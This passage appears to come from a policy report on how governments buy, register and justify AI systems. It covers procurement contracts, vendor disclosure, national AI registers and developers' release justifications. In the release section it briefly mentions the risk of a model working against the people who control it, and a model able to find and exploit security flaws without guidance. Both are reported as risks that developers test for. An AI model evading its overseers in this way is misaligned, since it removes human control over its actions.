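| Bids and scores | Evidence that the system works, and why the winner won | Vendors write the bids, the panel the scores | Bids rarely, scores sometimes |
| Contract | Limits on use, testing, price and exit | Lawyers, often from the vendor's template | Often, with parts blacked out |
| Acceptance test | Results on the department's own cases | The department or the vendor | Rarely published |
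| Renewal | Whether the system did what the business case promised | The contract manager | Often only a notice of the new term and price |

The tender and the contract are the easiest procurement records to obtain. They show what the department wanted and what it agreed to, but most of the evidence that the model works is in the bid and the acceptance test.

### Why the purchase settles so much

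Choosing the simple rule costs less before the department signs a contract, because signing commits it to paying the vendor for a fixed period. Johnson and colleagues found that cities had to sign contracts before they could use systems that vendors kept behind a paywall, and that the parties often did not renegotiate. Several employees regretted the terms only after a system had begun to do harm. One city that was struggling to reach its vendor discovered that its contract entitled it to five phone calls.

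A purchase can also settle questions of policy. In *Procurement as Policy*, Mulligan and Bamberger (2019) discuss software that estimates a defendant's risk for a sentencing court. Legislators could reasonably disagree about whether a defendant's gender should affect the estimate. According to The Regulatory Review's *Procuring the Algorithmic State With Better Policy Analysis*, there was little sign that the state had considered this question when it bought or used the software, and the evidence suggested that the vendor had decided it. American administrative law requires agencies to reason openly and forbids arbitrary decisions on matters of substance. Mulligan and Bamberger argue that agencies fail both requirements when they treat such a choice as ordinary contracting. They propose "contestable design", meaning software that shows the value judgements in its settings and lets people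 revise them after launch.

*Procurement as Policy* makes a legal argument. In practice, an agency cannot hold a public debate about most settings in the products it buys, but a department that buys a fraud model could easily list the two or three that matter most, such as the threshold for a flag and whether the model uses nationality, and record who chose them.

*The urban right to AI* (2026) describes a city's purchase of AI for public spaces as "a moment of democratic authorization", and proposes that the contract state what the city may not do with the system. Elected officials take part in these purchases in some places but not in others. Some of the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied put every contract before the city council, and others did not.

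Contracts can also separate the people who know how a system works from the people who know whom it will affect. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) examines vendors' software for identifying students who may be struggling. The vendor knows the training data and the model's objective, while the institution knows its students and how many advisers it has to help them. The paper argues that the contract keeps each side from using the other's knowledge in its decisions. A welfare department has the same problem if only the vendor knows what counted as fraud in the training data and only the department knows that a flag freezes the payment.

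### Buying without deciding

A department can also acquire AI without going through any of these steps. Most governments require a tender only above a certain price, and many AI tools cost very little. In some cities in the study, employees could buy a cheap subscription with an official purchasing card without telling anyone. One city's generative AI pilot cost $5. A procurement director explained that the price limits exist to direct scrutiny to the riskiest projects.

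The price of an AI system is a poor guide to its risk. Suppose the department requires a tender only for purchases above £25,000, and a vendor offers the fraud model for £20,000 a year. An official could buy it without a tender, even though it would use £684,000 of staff time and wrongly flag 9,800 people.

Free systems attract even less scrutiny. Palantir, an American data company, gave New Orleans its predictive policing technology as a "philanthropic gift". A free pilot needs no tender either, because the department pays nothing for it. The department may not write a business case until the vendor starts to charge, and by then the cost of removing the system has become a reason to buy it.

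Governments can also adopt a contract that another government has negotiated, which officials call piggybacking. This spares a small city the expense of running its own competition. But the city often adopts the contract without adding terms about AI, and any reasons recorded in the file concern the other government's residents.

Vendors also add AI to software that agencies already license. One city stopped paying for the video service Zoom because it was uncomfortable with its AI notetaker. Other city employees told Johnson and colleagues that they struggled to switch off AI features in office software their cities could not do without. M-25-22 does little about this, because it exempts common commercial products, such as word processors, that contain AI but have substantial other uses. For systems under contract, it asks agencies only to consider requiring vendors to give notice before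 adding AI features.

Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities acquire most of their AI without a tender. They did not count purchases, and their interviewees came mainly from large cities, so the exact share is unknown. Many of the tools may also be harmless. But reforms that only change tender documents will not affect any system acquired this way.

Three of the seven cities had set up an AI review outside the purchasing process, and such a review can also cover free and cheap tools. Another approach is to send every vendor arrangement, even a donation, through a central procurement review, as one city does. Reviewers also need the power to reject a product. When a vendor told one city's data chief that basic performance information was "proprietary", she was able to turn the product down because city policy required her approval. Reviewers in other cities had no such power, and many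 purchases went ahead although the vendor had not met the city's standards.

### What vendors tell buyers

In 2018 the law professors Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman published a study of what American governments knew about the algorithms they used. They had filed 42 public-records requests in 23 states about six predictive programs. Most governments did not disclose enough for anyone to judge whether the programs were accurate or fair, as Brauneis writes in *Algorithmic Transparency for Governments*. Often the agencies themselves did not know which data a vendor had used to train a program, or which facts about a person it took into account, according to Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*

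The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments formed in 2023, tried to fill this gap with its AI FactSheet. The form has 23 open-ended questions for vendors on topics such as training data, performance and bias. Kuehnert and colleagues studied the 39 forms vendors had submitted by October 2025 and scored the answers from one to three.

Vendors did best at saying what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 got full marks for this. Twenty-two got the lowest mark on training data, with answers such as "tens of thousands of images". Twenty-one reported no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a measure without giving a number. One vendor reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". A buyer could not tell from this figure alone whether the product was useful, as with the fraud model's 90 per cent.

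These vendors chose to fill in a form that might win them customers, so the results may not represent the whole market. The scores also reflect only what the vendors wrote down. Kuehnert and colleagues also interviewed vendors and officials, and found that vendors often treated the form as advertising, while officials wanted evidence. They advise governments to use the form to start a conversation and to run their own tests. One official thought a vendor had answered as well as it could because it felt safe in the relationship.

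Better answers from vendors would not help every buyer. A privacy specialist told Johnson and colleagues that her department asks vendors for their R-squared, a measure of how closely predictions fit the data, but does not know whether the figure is good. A comparison with the current process would help an employee in that position more than another statistic would.

### What a contract can require

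M-25-22 lists terms for American federal contracts. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of the government's buying, added a standard clause that took effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, by the law firm Wiley, explains that the clause covers large language models, the technology behind chatbots, where they are a material feature of the product and handle government data. It would not cover the fraud model in the example, which sorts claims by risk and doesn't generate text.

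| Term | M-25-22 | GSA clause |
|---|---|---|
| Access for testing | Vendors give agencies the access and time they need | Agencies may run automated tests on the system as their staff use it |
| Errors in local use | Agencies test on data that resemble their own cases and that the vendor cannot see | Agencies may assess truthfulness, bias and safety |
| Audit | The contract describes the vendor's tests, and agencies may share the results internally | Vendors supply a summary of the steps and sources that the system records |
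| Notice of changes | Agencies should consider requiring notice of new AI features | Notice within seven days of identifying a harmful change, and time to test a new version |
| Exit | Data and models that the agency can move elsewhere, and criteria for stopping where practicable | Suspension at any time, and deletion of government data at the end |

Error rates in local use are the most useful of these terms because the department can use them to hold the vendor to its claims. Suppose the vendor says its model flags 80 per cent of overpaid claimants and 10 per cent of everyone else. The department has checked 5,000 claims drawn at random and found 100 overpayments. If the vendor is right, the model should flag about 80 of the 100 overpayments (usually between 72 and 88, allowing for chance) and about 490 of the 4,900 correct claims (usually between 448 and 532). The contract could let the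 department reject a model that finds fewer than 72 overpayments or wrongly flags more than 532 claims, and a vendor that trusts its figures would risk little by agreeing to this.

The same sample would help when the model changes. Under the GSA clause, vendors must use reasonable efforts to let an agency run a major new version alongside the old one for at least 30 days, and a minor one for 15. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, points out that this does not guarantee access, and that the time is of little use to a buyer with no tests ready. A contractor that builds its product on another company's model may not control the timing. If that company retires the model, the contractor only has to tell the agency within five business days and make its best efforts to provide the replacement. Anthropic, for example, gave developers 61 days' notice that it would retire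 one of its Claude models on 30 November 2026.

Notice of harmful changes can also arrive late, because the seven days start only when the vendor identifies the problem, and by then the system may have been giving worse answers for months. The right to suspend is stronger, since the government may exercise it at any time. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that an earlier draft allowed suspension only until the vendor had fixed the problem.

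The exit terms can weaken accountability. When a contract ends, the GSA clause requires the vendor to permanently delete the government's data and anything it built for the government, including specially trained models, unless the agency directs otherwise in writing. This protects privacy and stops the vendor from reusing the material. But a person who appeals a year later may need the version of the system that was used in her case. An agency that uses an AI system for decisions about people should order the vendor to hand over a copy before deleting it.

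European public buyers can attach a set of voluntary model clauses to their contracts. A network of procurement specialists supported by the European Commission wrote the clauses and updated them in 2025 to match the AI Act. The full version is for high-risk systems, and a lighter version is for others. The clauses require the supplier to manage risks, document the system, submit to audits and help the buyer explain decisions to the people affected. They leave price, acceptance, intellectual property and liability to the rest of the contract, so a department that used them for the fraud model would still have to write its own acceptance test.

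American cities can borrow from the GovAI Coalition's Vendor Agreement, a ready-made addendum that requires vendors to plan for incidents, fix them, and let the government monitor and audit performance. Most of the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied planned to select the terms that mattered most to them. Few cities have the bargaining power of the federal government, whose clause overrides any conflicting terms of service. An employee who pays for a subscription by card normally accepts the vendor's terms as written.

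### Trade secrets

Vendors told Kuehnert and colleagues that their methods set them apart from competitors, and that public-records laws could let competitors obtain anything they write. Small firms without lawyers worried most about this. Many vendors also build on models from larger companies and cannot describe training data they have never seen. These are sensible reasons for a firm not to publish its source code or the details of how it trained a model.

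Trade secrets are a much weaker reason for hiding how well the product works. In Johnson and colleagues' study, vendors refused to give some cities accuracy figures for separate demographic groups, and also refused to say whether they would train their models on city data. A competitor could not rebuild the fraud model from the fact that 14 per cent of its flags were right. Disclosing that figure might cost the vendor sales, but trade secret law is not meant to protect vendors from embarrassment.

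Freedom-of-information laws help only in part. They do not directly cover the private companies that supply AI, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* notes, so if the department never asked for the vendor's validation study, it may have nothing to release. If it has the study, American federal law exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The Supreme Court made this exemption easier to use in 2019, when it held that information can count as confidential if its owner normally keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy, without proof that releasing it would cause substantial competitive harm. In the UK, an authority that relies on the equivalent exemption must also show that the public interest in withholding the information outweighs the public interest in releasing it.

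*Access to Algorithms*, a law article, finds that American governments frequently call their vendors' methods proprietary when affected people ask about them, and argues that records laws help those people more than scholars have recognised. Brauneis wants agencies and courts to treat trade secrecy as the limited exception it is meant to be. He also wants governments to write down their objectives and how they tested the system, because people cannot obtain records that do not exist.

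Contracts can determine what the buyer sees, but they often don't provide for disclosure to the public. Under M-25-22, a contract must not stop an agency from disclosing a vendor's test results internally, but it could still forbid the agency to tell claimants that most of the system's flags are wrong. A June 2026 draft of the GSA clause exempted trade secrets from the vendor's duty to supply documentation, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed that contractors would keep ownership of their intellectual property and asked GSA to narrow the clause's ownership provisions further.

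A department can avoid much of this conflict by dividing the documents before it invites bids. The vendor would describe its methods and training data in a confidential annex, which would let the department's reviewers ask better questions than a public form would. The department would publish the results of its own tests on its own claimants. If the tender says so, no bidder can later claim that it supplied those results under an assurance of privacy. Some vendors may not bid, which could leave the department with a worse product or none in a market with few suppliers. But a department that promises secrecy in the contract may have to black out the test results when a claimant's lawyer asks for them.

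## Public registers of AI systems

A claimant's lawyer can ask for a department's test results only if she knows that the department uses a model. In 2022, members of the UK's House of Lords said that without a central register it was "virtually impossible" to find out where the justice system used AI, according to *Peers call for national body to regulate use of AI* on the legal news site Legal Futures.

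A public register is a published list of the AI systems an authority uses, with the same types of information about each. Amsterdam and Helsinki launched two of the first in 2020, but few countries require their governments to publish one. Only 18 per cent of countries in the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) require the disclosure of government AI systems, the lowest result for any indicator. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) cites a survey of 36 countries by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. Thirty-five used AI in at least one area of government, but only three reported a compulsory list of uses and another ten a voluntary one.

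### How a tool gets into the British register

The UK government publishes a record of each tool under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which became compulsory for central government in February 2024. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) applies to departments and to other central bodies that serve the public or regularly deal with it. Local councils may publish records but do not have to.

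A tool needs a record if the public interacts with it directly, as with a chatbot, or if it significantly influences a decision that affects people. Scoring or sorting cases can count as influence, even if an official makes the final decision. The requirement depends more on how a tool is used than on its technology. Software that turns handwriting into text needs a record when a department uses it to read application forms, because it may misread some applicants' writing, but not when archivists use it on old documents.

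The duty starts at the pilot stage, and when a department stops using a tool, it has to mark the record as retired.

The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023) is a guide for the officials who fill in the form, which has two tiers. Tier 1 describes the tool in a few sentences for the general public. Tier 2, for readers such as journalists and campaigners, covers the official responsible, any supplier, the expected benefit, the process the tool replaces, the alternatives, staff training, appeals, performance and data. Most teams need three to five hours to write a record once they have collected the information.

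A department may leave out of its record whatever it could withhold under freedom-of-information law. It should normally publish the rest and explain each omission, as the DWP did for its Universal Credit model. It may publish nothing only in rare cases, such as when a tool's existence is secret. The government tells departments to be careful with commercial exemptions and to warn suppliers in the tender that it expects openness.

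Each department decides which of its own tools need a record. One named official searches for them, and a central team gives advice and uploads the finished records. Under the UK government's *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025), a department whose funding request falls into certain higher-risk categories also has to explain how it is meeting the duty to publish records, or why it isn't. Not meeting the duty does not lead to automatic rejection. A free pilot or a cheap subscription may never go through this check.

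The guide also warns officials that publishing a record "may invite attention and scrutiny from the public and media", and advises them to get their communications team's approval first. The warning is fair, but the prospect of scrutiny may also discourage a department from looking very hard for tools it has missed.

### The reasons each form collects

The Dutch Algorithm Register accepts entries from national bodies and municipalities. Canada's AI Register covers federal institutions. An executive order and an act of Congress require American federal agencies to submit inventories of their AI uses, which the Office of Management and Budget publishes in a combined file.

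| | UK | Netherlands | Canada | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records, by mid-2026 | 133 | 1,507 | 409 | 3,611 |
| Why the authority uses the system | Expected benefit | Goal, and considerations for and against | Expected results | Purpose and expected benefit |
| Alternatives it considered | Yes, and the previous process | No separate field | No | No |
| How well the system works | Model performance | No separate field | No | Whether the agency tested it, for high-impact uses in operation |
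| Who approved it | The senior official responsible, by job title | No | No | No, only whether the wider system has security approval |
| How people can appeal | Yes | No | No | For high-impact uses in operation |

The British form comes closest to a deployment justification, but it doesn't quite record who approved the system. It lists the senior official accountable for its use, who may have inherited the system from whoever chose it.

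A record can have every field and still give incomplete answers. The government's guide includes a model record for a fictional council that uses an algorithm to allocate school places. The council rejects its old spreadsheets because they depend on one employee's knowledge, which is a good reason. It estimates that the new tool will save five employees four weeks' work each. It also expects the tool to make fewer mistakes, but it doesn't say how many mistakes staff make with the spreadsheets, the figure a parent whose child lost a place would most want.

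Das and Guha compared 17 national and international lists by sorting their contents into 23 common fields. Every list gave the system's name and the organisation responsible. Only the Dutch and American lists had a field for risks, and only the French and Dutch lists had one for the legal basis. Das and Guha report a field for appeals only in the American inventory, although the British form has one too. The American inventory had 21 of the 23 fields, but agencies had filled in only 55 per cent of them on average, the lowest share of any list. Canada's entries are shorter, but their fields are more often filled in.

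### A reason that a reader can check

Two studies led by the computer scientist Dipto Das quote enough entries to show how much the reasons vary. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) quotes the stated aim of ProteBee, an AI tool in Canada's register: "reducing the analysis processing time by at least 50%". Because the target is a number, a journalist could ask how long an analysis took before, how long it takes now, and whether anyone checked that the faster ones were as good. If the tool had saved only 10 per cent, the department would have to explain why it kept it.

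The weaker example is Hurricane Score, ICE's former tool for rating the risk that a non-citizen would abscond. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) quotes ICE's statement that the tool "supports more consistent and efficient case reviews". ICE gave no figure and no baseline for comparison, but it did admit that an inaccurate score could lead to requirements that were too strict or too lenient. A lawyer could use that admission to ask for her client's score and the facts behind it, but she could do little with ICE's stated reason for using the tool. When ICE retired the tool in 2026, outsiders had no target for judging whether it had worked.

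Many entries in both countries resemble the second example. Canadian departments often cite lower workloads and shorter backlogs, and American agencies mostly cite savings in time and cost or gains in accuracy and consistency. These are legitimate aims, and an office with too few staff may have no better option. But the 2025 American form no longer covers the staff, budget and computing power a system needs, so an agency can claim that AI relieves a shortage without reporting the resources it uses.

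### Canada's 409 entries

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat published Canada's first register of AI uses in the federal government in November 2025. According to the Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025), the register drew on existing government data, which departments then validated. It left out AI built into low-risk commercial products, such as spell checkers.

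*Bureaucratic Silences* examines all 409 systems in the register, which come from 42 of the government's more than 200 departments and agencies. Some of the others may use no AI, or only products that the register excludes. But the register has no entry named Chinook, a well-known tool that the immigration department uses to process applications for visas and for study and work permits. Lawyers and researchers have raised concerns about it for years. The department may have listed it under another name, but a lawyer searching for Chinook would not find it.

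About 86 per cent of the systems are for government employees to use, but these systems can still affect the public. The border agency's SSAName3 flags high-risk travellers and goods, and uses 28 collections of personal information, more than any other system in the register. The entry doesn't explain how officers interpret a flag, so a traveller can't tell whether a flag is one hint among many or always leads to a search.

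In 24.4 per cent of entries, the department did not state its data practices. Other entries gave only a phrase such as "internal documents". Information about uncertainty was also often missing. Some departments called their system a pilot or an experiment, but others described theirs as accurate or reliable, even for tasks where mistakes are likely, such as checking identity documents by computer. A third group did not mention limitations or errors.

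A short register entry can't describe every way a system might fail, but Canada already has a longer document for that purpose, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA). The law professor Teresa Scassa, in *Canada's proposed AI Register*, suggests linking each entry to its AIA and to any privacy assessment. If an assessment is confidential, the entry could still give its date. Scassa would also add the stage at which a person checks the system's output, and evidence of whether the system has reduced backlogs, saved money or led to complaints. However, many systems have no published assessment to link to. *Bureaucratic Silences* cites a count that found government assessments for only 4 per cent of 303 automated tools, though not every tool needs one.

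The Secretariat calls the register a minimum viable product, a first version published to get comments. In its *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*, the Government of Canada had promised that the register would show how departments trained their models, how they measure success, and how they find and reduce bias. The published version has no fields for any of these. In June 2026 the government nonetheless marked the commitment as complete, citing as evidence a public consultation about what the next version should contain.

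### Coverage in the UK and the Netherlands

The British register had roughly 80 records in 2025, according to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026), and 133 by the middle of 2026. Nobody has published a reliable count of the tools that should be in it. Das and Guha compared the register with Public Sector Tech Watch, a catalogue covering many European countries, and could match only six of the catalogue's 135 UK records. The catalogue may include projects by councils and other bodies that have no duty to file, and some systems may appear under different names. Still, anyone who relied on either list alone would miss most of the records in the other.

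The Public Accounts Committee called for better compliance with the ATRS, according to *UK public sector AI use requires accountability to protect fundamental rights*, an article by Glitch, a charity that gave evidence to the committee. In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights reported in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* that people are often unaware that AI affects them and their rights. Its report covered companies as well as public bodies, and the committee called for a dedicated law and a new regulator.

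The Dutch register is more than ten times the size of the British one, partly because municipalities also submit entries. Of the entries that give a stage of development, 91 per cent describe systems in operation. Scassa counted 13 entries on policing, including facial recognition and predictive policing, which governments often treat as too sensitive to disclose. This is good evidence that an authority can publish basic facts about police systems without making them useless.

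Even when a register has many entries, citizens may not learn much from each one. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) reports that auditors, including Rotterdam's Court of Auditors in 2024, and academic researchers have found that entries either contain too little information to be useful or are too technical for the public. A two-tier form like the British one might help with technical language, but when an entry contains too little, an official has to get the missing information from the team that runs the system.

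The Dutch experience also suggests that registers can be useful inside government. Officials use them to learn which algorithms their own organisation has. They need to know this to justify using the algorithms, and it may also help them manage the risks.

### A new inventory every year

The American inventory is the largest of the four and the only one with several years of comparable records. It had 710 entries in 2023, 2,133 in 2024 and 3,611 in 2025. *Palimpsestic Accountability* traces individual systems through these releases and finds that the public can see more systems each year but does not always learn more about each one.

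The government changes the questions every year. The form grew from 10 fields to 62, and then shrank to 36. The 2025 version dropped the questions of whether a system could act without a person's direct involvement and whether its documentation was available for review. In 2024, agencies had answered the documentation question by reporting complete documentation for only 17 per cent of entries. The government also moved common commercial tools to a separate file, in which each agency reports only whether it uses them for certain tasks. Of 45 agencies, 37 named Microsoft Copilot, but the file does not cover the data they put into it or how they supervise its use.

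How an agency classifies an AI system determines how many questions the agency must answer about it. *Palimpsestic Accountability* follows 272 uses that agencies classed in 2024 as affecting people's rights or safety. In 2025 agencies classed 228 of these (84 per cent) as high-impact, the category that replaced the earlier ones. They no longer had to report impact assessments, monitoring or appeals for the other 44. Sixteen of those were presumed to be high-impact, so agencies had to explain why they did not qualify. Agencies did not have to explain the remaining 28, and gave no reason for 18 of them.

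The explanations agencies did have to write were often generic. All 32 from the Justice Department contained the same sentence, which repeated OMB's definition and said the system did not meet it. One was for LexisNexis Accurint, which the department had classed as affecting rights the year before, though it described the system's outputs in identical words both years. The sentence could be true of all 32 systems, but to check it, a reader would need to know what officials do with each system's output.

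Publishing the classifications did reveal one inconsistency. Two Justice Department bodies listed PATTERN, a tool that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending. The Office of Justice Programs classed it as high-impact, but the Federal Bureau of Prisons did not. A prisoner's lawyer could cite the first entry and ask the Bureau to explain why its own differs.

Agencies can also stop answering questions that they answered before. In 2024 the Department of Veterans Affairs described the data behind its Care Assessment Needs Score, including medical records and social history, and listed race or ethnicity, sex, age and socioeconomic status among the variables the model used. In 2025 it left the questions about data, demographic variables and personal information blank. The department accounted for 34 of the 46 data descriptions dropped between the two releases, and the Justice Department supplied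 105 of the 140 new ones. A reader's chance of learning about a system's data therefore depends heavily on which agency runs the system.

Few patients would notice such a change. The 2024 file had no identification numbers, 704 entries in 2025 also lacked them, and agencies sometimes rename their systems, so the researchers had to match entries with software and check the uncertain pairs by hand. They recommend that inventories use permanent identifiers, keep earlier versions of records, and give a reason for every reclassification. These steps would cost little, and giving reasons would also have helped with the unexplained changes that the Department of Homeland Security made to its inventory in July 2026.

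The Government Accountability Office reviewed 20 agencies' AI inventories and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15. Some of the missing answers are lawful, because agencies need not answer every question about every system. The public file would be easier to judge if it distinguished questions that did not apply from those the agency ignored.

### Lists that are empty, late or general

California's inventory of high-risk systems lists none, a result that the Federation of American Scientists questioned. The empty list could be correct under a narrow reading of the law, but it does not show which systems officials considered or why they excluded them. Someone who lost unemployment benefits because of the state's pandemic fraud checks cannot learn from it whether the state stopped using such systems or decided that the law did not cover them.

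The EU's database of high-risk AI systems will cover all member states. Entries from public authorities may contain few reasons for deploying a system, because the summaries of their fundamental rights impact assessments (FRIAs) need not explain why the authority wants to use AI. Under Article 49 of the AI Act, entries on policing, migration, asylum and border control go into a section closed to the public.

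Because of the Digital Omnibus, some older public-sector systems can stay outside the high-risk rules until August 2030. Until then, someone who finds no entry for a welfare model in her city will not be able to tell whether the city has no such model, has one that the rules don't yet cover, or has failed to register one.

Australian federal agencies publish transparency statements about their use of AI in general. Each statement must cover the agency's intentions in using AI, the types of use, any use that directly affects the public, monitoring and protection, compliance with policy and the law, the date of the last update and a contact. It does not have to list the agency's AI systems.

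The APS AI Tracker website stores each version of the statements and analyses them with an AI model. Its *Australian Digital Health Agency* page reports that the agency's statement contains all eight required elements. The page lists compliance and fraud detection among the agency's uses of AI, but the only tool the tracker found named was Microsoft 365 Copilot. An agency can evidently meet every requirement without disclosing which system it uses to detect fraud or whom that system checks.

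The tracker also marks wording that agencies share. On its page for the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, it marks a title that 11 other agencies use, a subheading that three others use, and a sentence about following government policy, which it labels as template language. This is weak evidence of copying, because agencies that follow the same standard will use the same headings. A bigger problem is that the rest of the department's statement is so general. It lists activities such as "identifying patterns and trends", which could describe a spreadsheet or a system for selecting grant applicants.

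At least one Australian agency already has the more useful document. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission, which regulates companies and financial services, keeps an internal register of its AI uses with a named owner for each, according to the tracker. It has also promised to report high-risk uses to the Digital Transformation Agency, which sets the government's AI policy. The commission could publish its register, with sensitive details removed, without collecting much new information.

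### Finding a system and challenging it

The best argument for registers is that people cannot object to a system they have never heard of, and finding one without a register can take years. Foxglove and its partners spent three years getting basic facts about a DWP fraud algorithm. The British form requires officials to supply those facts. With a record to start from, the groups could have spent that time investigating whether the algorithm singled out disabled people.

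Specialists gain the most from public registers. Canadian immigration lawyers, who already rely on published AIAs, can use a register to find systems that lack them. Journalists can compare entries from different agencies, such as the two for PATTERN. MPs can ask about tools by name, which makes it harder for a department to avoid the question by saying what it does not do "directly".

The case against registers is that they offer "visibility without contestability", in the words of *Bureaucratic Silences*. If a reader questions a weak reason or a blank field, the authority usually has no duty to reply. British records include a contact address, but the standard does not require the department to answer a complaint about a record or to reconsider the tool. A register can therefore inform a forum in Bovens's sense but cannot replace one.

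The critics also worry that officials will treat publication as sufficient. A minister questioned about a fraud model could cite its entry as proof of openness, even if the entry omits the error rates. This is a real risk, but an incomplete entry is still easier to criticise than no entry. An MP can ask why the performance field is blank, and a newspaper can print the Justice Department's repeated sentence beside the names of the 32 systems. The concern applies more strongly to general statements like the Australian ones, which can reassure readers without identifying any system to ask about.

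Registers would support challenges better if authorities had to answer questions about their entries within a fixed time, and if a parliamentary committee or an auditor regularly compared a sample of departments' tools with the published list. Independent checks proved useful under New York's hiring law, where state auditors found far more possible breaches than the city's own officials had. An auditor with access to a department's contracts and software could find unlisted tools much more easily than a member of the public could.

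Most people affected by an AI system will never search a register, however good it is. A welfare department that uses a model to detect fraud could reach them by printing the web address of the model's register entry in its letters to all claimants. Printing it only in letters to people the model had flagged might alert fraudsters.

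## How AI developers justify releasing a model

Many of the systems in these registers run on models that another organisation built. American agencies that use Microsoft Copilot, for example, had no part in the decision to release the language models it relies on, which AI companies trained and tested. Developers give their reasons for releasing a model in their own documents. A system card describes one model and how the developer tested it. A risk report, which Anthropic now publishes every few months, discusses the dangers of several models at once, including models that only the company's staff use.

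The parts of these documents that justify a release are mostly about whether a model could cause a catastrophe by helping someone make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computers, or by working against the people who are supposed to control it. A welfare department that builds a fraud check on a released model cannot learn from them how many honest claimants the check would wrongly flag, so it still has to justify its own deployment.

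### From a test score to a release

Large developers publish safety frameworks, which list the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. The company has been rewriting it since August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Other companies follow similar steps.

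OpenAI went through several of these steps in public with its model Astra. *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, concludes from the company's tests that with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's staff compared this result with the framework's Critical threshold. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach it, so it needed stronger safeguards before release. At that level the framework also requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model.

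Under the framework, a group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group then recommends which safeguards would be enough. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions. The company publishes its results, usually in a system card.

| Step | What it produces | Does it give a reason to release? |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Scores, and examples of what the model can do | No |
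| Threshold | A category, such as High or Critical | No, though a low category removes a reason to wait |
| Safeguards | Filters, monitoring and limits on access | In part, if tests show that they reduce the risk |
| Internal review | A recommendation on whether the safeguards are enough | Yes, but only about risk |
| Leaders' decision | Approval or refusal | Yes, because leaders can weigh the benefits and the cost of waiting |
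| Published report | Results and a conclusion | Only the reasons that the company includes |

Tests take up most of the pages in a typical system card, but they cannot justify a release. A model's failure to design a pathogen in a test is not a reason to sell it. The developer's leaders have to explain what the release is for and why it is worth the remaining risk, because only they are in a position to do so.

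Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 gives two reasons, both about risk, not to hold the model back. The card says that the model's abilities do not exceed those of Claude Mythos Preview, the company's most capable model, and that the risk of catastrophe from deploying it "remain[s] low given our current mitigations".

Comparing a new model with an earlier one saves a developer from repeating the whole argument for every small improvement. But whether the comparison justifies a release depends on how good the argument for the earlier model was and whether the same people could use that model. Suppose a company lets 50 vetted security firms use a powerful model, then justifies releasing a slightly weaker one to everybody by saying it is no more capable. The weaker model could easily do more harm, because criminals can sign up for it.

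### What the EU asks a developer to explain

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* has the fullest official list of what a developer should explain. The code is voluntary, and companies can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies to models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable general-purpose models, which could cause large-scale harm. Companies that sign it must send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time they put such a model on the market.

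One part of that report has the title "Reasons for proceeding". The developer has to give a detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable, the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and an account of how it made the decision, including whether outsiders influenced it. A developer worried about biological weapons might write something like this:

| The Code asks | What a developer might write |
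|---|---|
| Why is the risk acceptable? | In a trial, novices who used the model got no further with a difficult laboratory procedure than novices who used a search engine |
| When would that cease to hold? | If we connected the model to laboratory equipment, or if somebody published a reliable way around its refusals |
| How did the company decide? | The chief risk officer recommended release with extra monitoring, an outside evaluator wanted two more weeks of tests, and the chief executive approved the release without them |

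Most of the other instruments, including Canada's scored assessment, lack the second answer. Under the Code, a developer has to update its report if one of its own conditions comes true, if the model's abilities or uses change materially, or if a serious incident occurs. It must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, with a few exceptions. If the risk stops being acceptable, the developer has to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

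The developer decides what counts as "acceptable", but the Code limits its freedom to do so after the fact. For each risk, the developer has to define measurable levels, including at least one the model has not reached, and explain why staying below a given level is safe. It has to leave a margin for error because tests can underestimate a model and users can defeat safeguards. The executive who monitors the risks must not also run research or product development. Canada requires less separation for the official who completes its assessment.

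The Code also lets a developer acting in good faith deliver the full report up to 15 business days after the deadline, but only if it immediately sends an interim report that gives its reasons for proceeding. The developer can therefore submit its test results up to three weeks after the release.

The Code requires developers to address a model's risks but not its benefits. A developer can complete "Reasons for proceeding" without saying what the model is good for, who needs it, or what would be lost if the company waited three months. The AI Office receives the report, but the release doesn't need its approval. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the office is a forum in Bovens's sense. Developers publish a summary for the public only where it is necessary for assessing or reducing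 the risks. The Code requires this summary to describe the results and safeguards at a high level, but not the reasons for proceeding.

### California and New York

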